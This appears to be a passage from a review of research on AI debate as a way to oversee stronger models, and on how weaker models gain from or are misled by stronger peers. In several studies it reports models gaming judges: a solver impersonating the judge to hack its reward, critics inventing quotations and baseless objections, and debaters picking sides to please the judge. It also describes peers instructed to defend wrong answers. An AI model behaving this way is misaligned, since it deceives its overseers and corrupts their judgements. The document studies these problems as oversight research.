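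"AI Safety via Debate" also tested debate between programs. A judge program shown six random pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and took turns revealing six pixels to the judge. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar was credited with a win if any of the nine wrong digits would have fooled the judge. When the liar did not have to commit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4%, so a good part of the advantage came from that rule.

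The obvious objection is that, unlike pixels, sentences can be false. In a debate about medicine or history, a dishonest debater can invent evidence, and a simple falsehood may take fewer words than the truth.

The opponent also has to be able to find the flaw. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to about a billion, which the judge has no time to count. She must also state how many are in the lower half of that range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too, and Bob has to point out which. They split that half the same way, and after about 30 splits one number remains. The judge checks whether it is prime and knows who lied.

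A judge that can only do quick calculations can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify, by checking one proposed solution. When perfect players debate using this procedure, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length.

But Bob can only point to the false half if he can count the primes himself. Irving and colleagues accept that a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute, and they suggest using copies of one model to keep the players even. Copies may share a blind spot, though, so neither would notice the error. Irving and colleagues also say their method does not solve the case of a simulation with random steps. A liar can choose random outcomes that make each step look plausible but the final result extremely unlikely, so the opponent may have no single step to attack.

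Finally, the judge has to recognise the flaw after the opponent points it out, and that may require more than one exchange. In another of their examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped before Bob's answer would choose Alaska instead of Bali. The judge may also lack the concepts to follow the argument, or may accept whatever fits an existing opinion. Irving and colleagues list both worries and leave them to experiments.

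Their proof covers perfect players, and they only hope that nearly perfect ones would also be honest. It does not show what happens while models are improving but still make many mistakes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states that, in the meantime, the ability to refute would have to grow along with the general ability to argue.

### The first tests with language models

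In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the first strong evidence that truth advantage grows with debaters' skill. They asked questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One copy of a model argued for the right answer and another for the most tempting wrong one. Each debate had three rounds, and each argument could be at most 150 words long. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

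Model judges were right 48% of the time with only the question and the two answers, 54% after hearing a single consultant, and 76% after a debate. Human judges were right 60%, 78% and 88% of the time under the same conditions. The model judges started at about the level of guessing, so almost all of their 52-point truth advantage after a debate (76% right minus 24% wrong) came from the debate.

To create debaters of different strength, Khan and colleagues had a model write several versions of each argument and let another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. Twenty such debaters, built from four models, met in a tournament. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use:

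chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Each debater received one rating for debates in which it argued for the correct answer and another for those in which it argued for the wrong one. A lead of 100 rating points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 means 76%. The rating for correct answers was higher, and the gap widened as debaters became more persuasive overall. Judges were also more accurate when copies of a more persuasive debater argued with each other on new questions. With a single consultant, choosing the most convincing arguments helped more when the consultant was wrong, and judges became less accurate.

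The hidden story makes this a favourable test of debate because the judge can trust the quotations, much like the pixel in the photograph. Compared with showing judges both arguments and quotations, accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues showed only the arguments and rose when they showed only the quotations, so the debaters' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. They also saw debaters concede when arguing for a wrong answer. They changed the prompts and used more plausible wrong answers to reduce this, but some of the truth advantage may still reflect a reluctance to argue for falsehoods, like the reluctance that lowered capable models' scores in Dementaviciute's false-claim test.

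Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the result holds when the judge has the same information as the debaters. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. The debaters were usually Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

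Debate again helped when only the debaters could read a source article, though judges did even better when they could read the article themselves. On the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges at most a small advantage over answering alone. Stronger debaters led to more accurate judges, but the effect was smaller than in the earlier study.

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed it would score 50%. Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose its answer, and judges then believed it as readily when its choice was wrong as when it was right. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted right ones slightly less often. An opponent therefore helps most when the stronger model is often wrong.

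### Human judges and model judges

In debates published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested much newer models without hidden text, and had judges pick a statement before and after reading. The statements covered ten topics, such as mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and the 3D printing of organs. About half the human judges started with the right general belief about the topic, such as that working quantum computers exist.

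The study includes 507 human decisions under five procedures. When human judges read a debate and then answered the same question again, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. The final truth advantage was only about 15 points because they started below chance. Accuracy among judges who questioned a single consultant went from 51.25% to 48.75%. When judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one, accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but that gain could easily be due to chance.

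Groups of people did better. When votes were weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.83% before the debate to 65.28% after it. Discussing the debate after reading it did not improve accuracy, which stayed near 63% in those groups. In the pooled results for single judges and discussion groups, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% of the time when they gave a confidence of at least 75.

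The results for model judges were mixed:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's loss was close to significant (p = 0.068), and its accuracy also fell by about 8 points after listening to a consultant. For Gemma, the wrong debater won slightly more often than the right one. Measuring only accuracy after the debate would show a large truth advantage, about 58 points, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, even though this judge was more accurate before the debate.

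Most of these judges already knew the answers, so debate could add little. Carro and colleagues therefore also gave the judges a general belief, right or wrong, in their instructions. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further toward the belief it had received. Its accuracy rose from 91.41% to 93.43% with the right belief and fell from 13.13% to 8.08% with the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with the wrong belief rose from 3.54% to 20.2%. The instructions told judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds for good reasons, so the judges may have kept their assigned beliefs partly because they were following instructions.

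In a further experiment, panels of three or seven of these judges discussed each debate after reading it. Carro and colleagues recorded what happened to judges in the minority:

| Panel | Minority judges with the right belief who gave up the right answer | Minority judges with the wrong belief who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
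| Three judges, different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels made up of copies of one model, judges with the right answer gave way more often than judges with the wrong one, although they had reported more confidence. In panels of different models, judges with the wrong answer gave way more often. The difference between the two kinds of panel is clear with seven judges but could be chance with three. Mixing models may not be the reason for it, because the judges in the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds. The single-model result still counts against a general truth advantage, because the judges had equal ability and having the right answer did not help the minority hold out. Forcing a single-model panel of three to agree lowered its accuracy from 48.96% to 44.04%, mostly because panels with a correct majority switched to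 a wrong answer during discussion.

### Critics that see more than the judge

One explanation for the mixed results is that debate helps only when the debaters can tell the judge something it would have missed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and on visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that changes one grid of coloured squares into another. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic before the judgement and could agree or disagree.

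They scored judges by macro-F1. F1 combines how many of the judge's "correct" verdicts are right with how many correct solutions it finds, and macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for "incorrect" verdicts. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, compared with hearing only the proposer:

| Stronger model and judge | Capability gap | Change in the judge's score |
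|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 50.0 points | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 31.7 points | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (programming) | 13.2 points | −0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B (programming) | 8.7 points | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (programming) | 8.5 points | +14.0 |

The gain in the last row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. The stronger model solved more tasks than the judge in all five pairs, but the critic helped in only three. The size of the capability gap does not distinguish the pairs where the critic helped from those where it didn't, since the pair with the smallest gap had a large gain and a pair with a bigger gap had none.

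In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, while in the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at it. Judges in the successful pairs also nearly always worked through the solution themselves. By contrast, when GPT-OSS-20B reached a right verdict, it had checked the solution in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The same two pairs lacked both a better-informed critic and a judge who checked the solution, so the study cannot show whether either alone would be enough.

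Their results support a modest part of the argument for debate, that an opponent can expose an error, since the critic mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. But nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Long exchanges are supposed to make debate powerful in theory, yet judges here reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases with or without the later rebuttals.

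A weak judge may also do better if the debaters cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, work through their disagreements step by step and present the judge with what they agree on. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper's explanation is that a weak judge finds an agreed solution easier to check than two sophisticated, contradictory arguments. The comparison does not measure the risk that the cooperating models share an error and neither exposes it.

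### Training models to win debates

Choosing the best of several arguments draws only on what a model can already do, whereas training can teach it new ways to win, honest or not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported an encouraging early result on the kind of hidden-text questions that Khan and colleagues used. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) removed the hidden text and trained a much more capable model.

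RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is a method in which one model scores another's answers and training pushes the second model toward high scores. Its weakness is reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. They compared three kinds of training:

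| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge also sees a critic's objections | 74.7% |
| An answer checker replaces the judge | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap. More usefully, it kept accuracy near its peak. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of right answers fell. The model had learned to insert remarks into its solutions that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. This behaviour did not develop with a critic.

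Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues supports the claim that honesty is the easier way to win. They instructed the model to give wrong answers, but training still brought it back to about the same peak accuracy as before. They think ignoring the instruction was the simplest way for the model to get a reward. That holds only if the judge usually rewards correct answers.

The critic, however, did not become honest. Its reward was the share of the judge's votes that rejected the solution, so it gained from attacking every solution, including correct ones. As the solver improved, the critic argued the wrong side more often, in about three of four debates once the solver reached 75% accuracy. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but during training it stopped doing so and learned to object to ambiguities in the wording. This differs from the original proposal, in which both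 players may give the same answer and neither has to lie.

In early trials without a word limit, the critic also won on almost all problems by writing longer and longer objections, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of 50 to 150 words on each critique stopped this, though it left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and allowing it fewer than fifty words, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, whereas rebuttals did not help the judge in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

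Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to accurately label solutions as right or wrong when trained to do so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the true verdict. They suspect that the judge responded too little or too erratically to the critic's arguments for the critic to learn much. Persuading a judge of the truth may be harder than identifying it, and the argument for debate depends on models learning to persuade.

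Other training experiments gave less encouraging results. In one from 2026, described by Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues trained debaters against a weaker judge on mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections and the judge became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues point out that the problems were easy for the starting model and that the researchers had to limit its reasoning artificially. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, studied prover–estimator debate, a variant meant to stop dishonest models from winning with arguments that are too hard to check. Their trained models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that carried no information, although in theory the game favours honesty. In all these experiments, the solver could become more accurate while the critic became better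 at defending falsehoods.

### Arguing for what the model believes

Most of these studies treat arguing for the wrong answer as lying, but a model that sincerely holds a wrong answer isn't lying, and it may argue as well as an honest opponent defending the right one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, separated belief from truth by using questions without a correct answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for their opinion on each question five times, and again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models held steady views. The models then debated, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winners.

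The models were more persuasive when they argued for the position they held, both in debates and as lone consultants. But when GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated the one against the model's own view higher in quality, especially in clarity and relevance.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the judges had different tasks. Haiku read a whole exchange and chose a side, while GPT-5 compared the arguments directly. A model may write more carefully when it defends a view it doesn't hold, and still lose because that view is harder to defend or because the judge shares the model's own opinion. Haiku may well share many of the debaters' moral opinions, so part of the apparent advantage of conviction could come from the judge agreeing with the debater.

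The 2025 study is also relevant to the idea that debaters stay honest when they can choose their side. Before some debates, the researchers told the models that the judge was a person whose outlook conflicted with the models' own view, and let them choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the side that fit the judge's outlook.

If models argue best for what they believe, truth advantage depends on how often their beliefs are right. As an illustration, suppose a model wins 60% of debates when it argues for its own belief and 40% when it argues against it, on questions with two possible answers. If its belief is right on 80% of the questions, it wins 56% of the time on the correct side (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40) and 44% on the wrong side, a truth advantage of 12 points. In general:

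truth advantage = (2 × share of beliefs that are right − 1) × (win rate for own belief − win rate against it)

The same model would have a truth advantage of 20 points if all its beliefs were correct and none if only half were. A stronger model could therefore show a larger truth advantage just because it is right more often, without being any better at exposing lies. On questions where only 30% of the model's beliefs are correct, the formula gives −8 points, and the judge would do better to side against the model.

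## Capability transfer: what weaker models gain and risk by listening to a stronger one

In a consensus debate, a weaker model can gain accuracy just by adopting a stronger one's answers. This is capability transfer, in which the discussion spreads right answers that the strongest model already had. In capability composition, the models combine what each knows to reach right answers that none of them had at the start, as ChatGPT did after reading Bard's reasoning about the 200-gigabyte download.

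Capability transfer and composition both raise a mixed team's score, but only composition lets the team do something that no single member can. A team that only uses transfer has to beat the stronger model working alone to be worth running, and its accuracy depends on that model staying right.

In their November 2026 study, Nilayam and colleagues tried to separate the two by running four teams of three on the same questions:

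- three copies of the receiver
- three copies of the peer
- two copies of the receiver and one of the peer
- the same mixed team, with the peer under instructions to defend a wrong answer

Each model answers alone and then revises its answer four times. The gain from a peer is again the receivers' improvement in the mixed team minus the improvement of the receiver-only team. The main results cover only the first exchange, because later answers also depend on earlier changes.

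The gain depends partly on how readily receivers adopt right answers, which Nilayam and colleagues call reception:

reception = (wrong receivers that become right after the first exchange with a right peer) ÷ (all wrong receivers whose peer was right)

One receiver, one peer and one task make up a direction. The same two models can supply two directions, since GPT-4.1 may learn from Gemini-2.5-Flash or the other way round. Six of the nine directions use the 262 hard MATH problems, and three use GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems:

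| Receiver | Peer | Task | Capability gap (points) | Reception | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | −9.7 | 14.7% | +1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | −4.8 | 36.9% | +0.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4.1 | MATH | −3.5 | 32.5% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | MATH | +3.5 | 83.3% | +4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH | +4.3 | 83.1% | +4.8 |
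| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K | +4.8 | 78.5% | +3.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH | +14.7 | 63.0% | +11.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | +23.3 | 17.9% | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH | +36.0 | 71.0% | +28.2 |

A positive gap means the peer was stronger. Receivers gained an average of 9.6 points with stronger peers and 0.5 with weaker ones. Nearly all of the improvement came from corrections. Averaged over the nine directions, receivers with a different peer had a correction rate 20.4 points higher than the receiver-only teams, while their corruption rate hardly changed.

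GPT-4.1, the weaker model, was right and Gemini wrong in 7.2% of cases, and Gemini adopted about a third of those correct answers. But copies of Gemini corrected 17.1% of their errors without GPT-4.1 and 20.6% with it, so GPT-4.1 added little. Even a model that often adopts a peer's correct answers may not gain overall. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, a weaker peer led the other model to change right answers to wrong ones almost as often as wrong answers to right ones.

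### The gain formula

Nilayam and colleagues summarise the nine directions in one formula:

gain ≈ constant × positive capability gap × reception

The fitted line predicts a receiver's gain by multiplying the positive capability gap by reception and by a constant of 1.088, then adding about 0.6 points for every pairing of receiver and peer. The positive capability gap is the gap when the peer is stronger and zero otherwise. For example, when Qwen-2.5-7B is the receiver and Gemma-3-12B is the peer on the hard MATH problems, the gap is 9.1 points and reception is 62.2%. Their product is 5.7 points, and the fitted line predicts a gain of 6.8 points. The measured gain was 7.89 points.

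This gain came from Qwen correcting wrong answers more often than it gave up right ones. In 16.5% of cases only Gemma was right at the start, and Qwen corrected itself in 62.2% of them, which added 10.24 points. In another 7.5% only Qwen was right, and it gave up its answer in 31.4% of them, which subtracted 2.35 points. The difference, 7.89 points, matches the gain exactly partly by luck, because the count leaves out problems on which both models started right or both started wrong.

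The same count explains why the formula is partly built into the measure:

capability gap = (share of cases where only the peer is right) − (share where only the receiver is right)

gain ≈ (share where only the peer is right) × reception − (share where only the receiver is right) × (rate at which the receiver gives up those answers)

If the peer is right on nearly everything that the receiver gets right, the second term in each line is close to zero. The gain is then close to the gap times reception by arithmetic, whatever the models are like. GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.1-70B nearly meet this condition, since GPT-OSS alone was right in 38.1% of cases and Llama alone in 2.0%. Reception and the gain are also both calculated from the receivers' answers after the first exchange. The formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in gains across the nine directions, but Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge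 that much of that agreement would appear even if the idea behind the formula were wrong.

The fit also depends heavily on one direction. The capability gap alone accounts for 77.6% of the variation, which makes reception look important. But without Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, the gap alone accounts for 99.3%, and adding reception raises this only to 99.5%. That pair was run only once, on 100 questions. Its gap of 23.3 points would suggest a gain of about 15, but very low reception held the gain to 5.0. This case illustrates why reception might matter, but it is weak evidence that reception usually does.

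Nilayam and colleagues therefore tested the formula on two directions that they had not used to derive it. They kept Qwen-2.5-7B as the receiver and changed only its peer, so that the problems, the rules and the receiver-only comparison stayed the same:

| | Gemma-3-12B as peer | GPT-OSS-120B as peer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 9.1 points | 21.5 points |
| Reception | 62.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen's correction rate | 25.3% | 42.9% |
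| Qwen's corruption rate | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| Gain after the first exchange | 7.89 points | 16.92 points |
| Gain after the last round | 11.05 points | 21.37 points |

They then predicted the gain with each peer from the reception measured with the other. This test matters more than the fit because the reception and the gain no longer come from the same answers. From the debates with Gemma, they predicted a gain of 15.14 points with GPT-OSS and measured 16.92. In the other direction, they predicted 6.59 and measured 7.89. Both predictions were somewhat low but close, and they used the same fitted constant.

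The test supports the role of the capability gap more strongly than the role of reception. Because Qwen's reception was almost the same with both peers, a line based on the gap alone would have done nearly as well, predicting about 13.8 and 6.2 points. It is also uncertain whether the two receptions are really that close, since GPT-OSS's figure could be up to 13 points lower or 10 points higher than Gemma's. A harder test would keep the same peer and use receivers with very different receptions. Across the nine directions, neither the size of the gap nor the receiver's room for improvement predicted reception well, so reception has to be measured for each new pair.

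By the last round, Qwen-2.5-7B paired with GPT-OSS answered 79.2% of the problems correctly, a point below GPT-OSS alone. The small model nearly matched one with 17 times as many parameters, but only while it could read the larger model's responses.

### Right answers lost and right answers created

If discussion mainly transfers answers, a team should score about as well as its strongest member. If discussion combines answers, the team should approach or exceed the score of a perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever any member has it. In the five mixed teams for which Nilayam and colleagues had complete records, the majority's best score never exceeded the peer's best score in the same team, while the perfect chooser scored 4.7 to 23.0 points higher than the majority.

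They also counted how often teams lost or created a right answer. A team loses a right answer when at least one member had it at the start but the majority is wrong after the last round. It creates one when no member had it at the start but the majority is right after the last round.

| Peer and two receivers | Right answers lost | Right answers created |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B with Llama-3.1-70B | 13.40% | 2.58% |
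| GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-4.1 | 7.51% | 1.65% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash with GPT-4.1 | 6.89% | 1.91% |
| GPT-4.1 with Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.29% | 2.04% |
| Gemma-2-2B with Llama-3.2-1B | 30.00% | 1.00% |

Every team lost 3.6 to 30 times as many right answers as it created. That doesn't mean the discussion did harm, because no real team can always pick the right answer when one of its members has it. In the team of GPT-OSS and two Llamas, at least one member was right on 82.5% of the problems at the start, but a majority was right on only 45.2%. By the end, the majority was right on about 72%, so a vote at the start would have lost far more right answers than the debate did.

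The created answers are the best sign of composition in these data, though a model can also find a right answer by trying again. The peer's best score is not an entirely fair ceiling, since the peer had also read its teammates' answers. Two closely matched teams scored slightly higher than three copies of their peer debating each other. GPT-OSS with two copies of GPT-4.1 reached 81.4%, against 80.8% for three copies of GPT-OSS, and Gemini with two copies of GPT-4.1 reached 82.5%, against 81.6% for three copies of Gemini. These scores are from the best rounds, picked with hindsight, so differences of less than a point could reflect a little composition but do not establish it.

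More varied answers did not help by themselves. Nilayam and colleagues gave three copies of Gemma-3-12B different instructions (to be careful, critical or concise) and different amounts of randomness. At the start, at least one of these copies was right on 70.0% of the hard problems, compared with 67.8% for identical copies. But the varied team's majority answer was never right on more than 63.7% of the problems, while the identical copies' majority answer reached 67.9%.

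A team of different models can be more accurate than its best member, but a majority vote is enough to achieve this without debate. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) built 80 teams of three small open-weight models. They compared a three-round debate, which produces nine answers, with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. Debate was right 88.4% of the time and the vote 89.4%, a small but statistically significant difference that recurred on a second set of problems. Accuracy rose with the members' strength, from 75.6% for three weak models to 93.7% for three strong ones.

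In 19 combinations of team and task, a weak or middling team that debated beat its own best member by at least 10 points. Debate raised accuracy in those cases by 13.5 points on average, but voting without debate raised it by 16.4, because the models' errors cancelled out. Mixed teams that debated overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model. Nearly all of the improvement came with the first exchange, which is consistent with models adopting each other's ready-made answers. The voting result applies to small models, and debates between much larger ones might differ.

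*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also compares mixed and same-model debates, and its mixed teams only occasionally beat the best same-model team. One possible case of composition is *WISE* (2025), a system in which some models solve problems and others comment on the solutions. On SMART-840, a set of problems with and without images, a pairing of two weak models scored lower than every other pairing but clearly higher than the better of the two models alone. However, GPT-4o coordinated every pairing, so this stronger third model may explain part of the improvement.

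### When the stronger model is wrong

Even an honest stronger model is sometimes wrong, and receivers then follow it more often than the small corruption rates suggest. When Qwen-2.5-7B was right and GPT-OSS was wrong, Qwen gave up its correct answer 31.2% of the time. The resulting loss was only 0.64 points because such disagreements made up 2.0% of cases, about 30 in all. Llama-3.1-8B gave up its correct answer 84.2% of the time when Qwen-2.5-7B disagreed and was wrong. A persuasive model that is nearly always right does little damage, mainly because its errors are rare.

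Nilayam and colleagues removed that protection by instructing the peer to defend a wrong answer, while keeping the model, its place in the team and the rules the same. Qwen finished 21.4 points above the receiver-only team with an honest GPT-OSS, but 6.2 points below it when GPT-OSS defended wrong answers. About three quarters of this 27.6-point swing is the lost benefit of an honest peer, and the rest is the drop below the receiver-only team's score.

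The harm took time to build up. After the first exchange, Qwen had given up only 6.0% of its right answers when GPT-OSS was instructed to be wrong, compared with 31.2% when GPT-OSS was honestly mistaken. This is probably because honest mistakes cluster on hard problems, where Qwen's right answers are less secure, while an instructed GPT-OSS is wrong on easy problems too.

Gemma-3-12B caused a reversal of similar size, so the result does not show that the strongest peer is the most dangerous one. By the last round, Qwen scored 11.05 points above the receiver-only team with an honest Gemma and about 7.9 points below it with a Gemma defending wrong answers, a swing of 18.96 points. This happened even though Gemma followed the instruction consistently in only 68.5% of cases, compared with 99.75% for GPT-OSS. The capability gap did matter in the first exchange, however. Across the nine directions,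 peers defending wrong answers raised the corruption rate by 10.2 points when the peer was normally the stronger model and by only 0.4 when it was the weaker.

A stronger model can both correct and mislead a weaker one because a model that needs help can't fully check the help it gets. Qwen would make fewer errors if it could reliably tell valid solutions to hard problems from invalid ones. Because it can't, a stronger model may also persuade it with a wrong solution that looks convincing. Making Qwen harder to persuade in general doesn't solve this, because it would also accept fewer corrections, as Hussain and Nielbo found with reflection.

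Batra and colleagues made models answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, and found signs that models often settle on an answer first and then write reasoning that elaborates it. When a model changed its answer during debate, the immediate answer already matched its eventual answer in 65.4% of cases for Qwen3.5-9B, 52.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 48.5% for Gemma-4-E4B. When models reconsidered without peers, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%.

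The receivers may still check some of what they're told, since a model can process an argument while reading it. The content of the messages mattered. For Qwen3.5-9B, a peer's reasoning without its final answer moved the receiver more than twice as far toward the peer's position as the final answer alone did. But the peer and receiver were copies of one small model, so the experiment shows how a peer's message takes effect, not what a stronger peer adds.

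Receivers also copy specific errors. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines 51 cases in which a model went from a right answer to a wrong one after reading a wrong message from another model. In 49 of them, the model adopted the wrong answer in that message. Attributing the message to a teammate, a tool or no stated source made no detectable difference. But in experiments by Batra and colleagues and by Shapira and colleagues, a peer had more influence when it was said to have a record of being right on similar questions.

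Even so, a model that readily accepts right answers does not necessarily accept wrong ones as readily. With GPT-OSS as the peer, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had similar reception, 63.0% and 71.0%, but when GPT-OSS defended wrong answers, Qwen gave up 2.3% of its right answers and Llama gave up 30.9%. In eight of the nine directions, reception was higher than the rate at which receivers gave up right answers to a wrong peer. Qu and colleagues found small models easier to mislead than to correct, but their invented peers sent only an option letter, while the peers here wrote out their solutions.

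### How one peer changes the direction of revisions

The companion study by the same group, *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (June 2026), follows the answers that honest members change. Its clearest results come from Llama-3.1-70B on the hard MATH problems. The changes in the table are those made in the first exchange, as a share of all the honest members' answers:

| Team | Changed to a right answer | Changed to a wrong answer | Harmful share of changes | Accuracy after the last round |
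|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Llama | 1.3% | 11.0% | 89.1% | 41.8% |
| Two copies of Llama, honest GPT-OSS | 27.3% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 71.1% |
| Two copies of Llama, GPT-OSS defending wrong answers | 4.4% | 39.8% | 90.0% | 21.8% |

Accuracy here means the accuracy of the honest Llama copies. An honest peer made the copies change their answers more than three times as often, and most of the extra changes were corrections. A peer defending wrong answers made them change just as often, but toward wrong answers.

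The harmful share, which also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, is easy to misread because it doesn't show how many harmful changes occurred. It was 89.1% for the all-Llama team and 90.0% for the team with the wrong GPT-OSS, although the wrong peer more than tripled the number of harmful changes. The honest peer reduced the harmful share but slightly increased the number of harmful changes.

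The same pattern was weaker for other models. With GPT-4.1 as receiver, three copies had a harmful share of 73.6% and a final accuracy of 74.8%. An honest GPT-OSS peer lowered the harmful share to 58.8% and raised accuracy to 81.4%. With a wrong GPT-OSS peer, the harmful share was 75.7% and accuracy was 74.5%, both close to the results for three copies.

The study also measures corruption more closely with the flip rate, the share of questions that all the honest members had right at the start but at least one had wrong at the end. In a team of three honest Llamas, the flip rate was 13.6%. It rose to 30.8% when one copy defended wrong answers, then fell to 6.1% when GPT-OSS replaced one of the two honest Llamas and the misleading copy remained. An honest stronger model can thus help a team withstand a misleading member. However, some of the drop occurs because the flip rate now includes GPT-OSS's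 answers, and GPT-OSS would probably have kept more right answers than the Llama it replaced.

Someone who adds a peer may not know whether it is trustworthy. The study addresses this with a break-even probability, the chance of a misleading peer at which the expected benefit of adding one falls to zero:

break-even probability = (gain with an honest peer) ÷ (gain with an honest peer + loss with a misleading peer)

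For Llama, the published break-even probability of a misleading peer is 98.4%. This figure is based on the harmful share, which barely reflects the misleading peer's effect, so adding GPT-OSS seems worthwhile in almost any circumstances. Measured by final accuracy, an honest peer adds 29.3 points and a misleading one subtracts 20.0, which puts the break-even probability at 59%. For the team with Llama-3.2-1B as receiver and Gemma-2-2B as peer, the same change of measure lowers it from the published 76.5% to 34%.

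All these peers were following a simple instruction to be wrong. Other research has found that attackers designed to be persuasive can lower a whole team's accuracy.

### A stronger model that gained from a weaker one

The debates between Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 don't fit the gain formula. Qwen3 was the stronger model by about 6 points, so the formula predicts almost no gain for it, but its accuracy rose by 5.25 points. The gains were largest on counterfactual questions, which ask how things would have turned out under different circumstances. On these, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 71.53% to 80.35% and DeepSeek-R1's from 67.94% to 80.04%.

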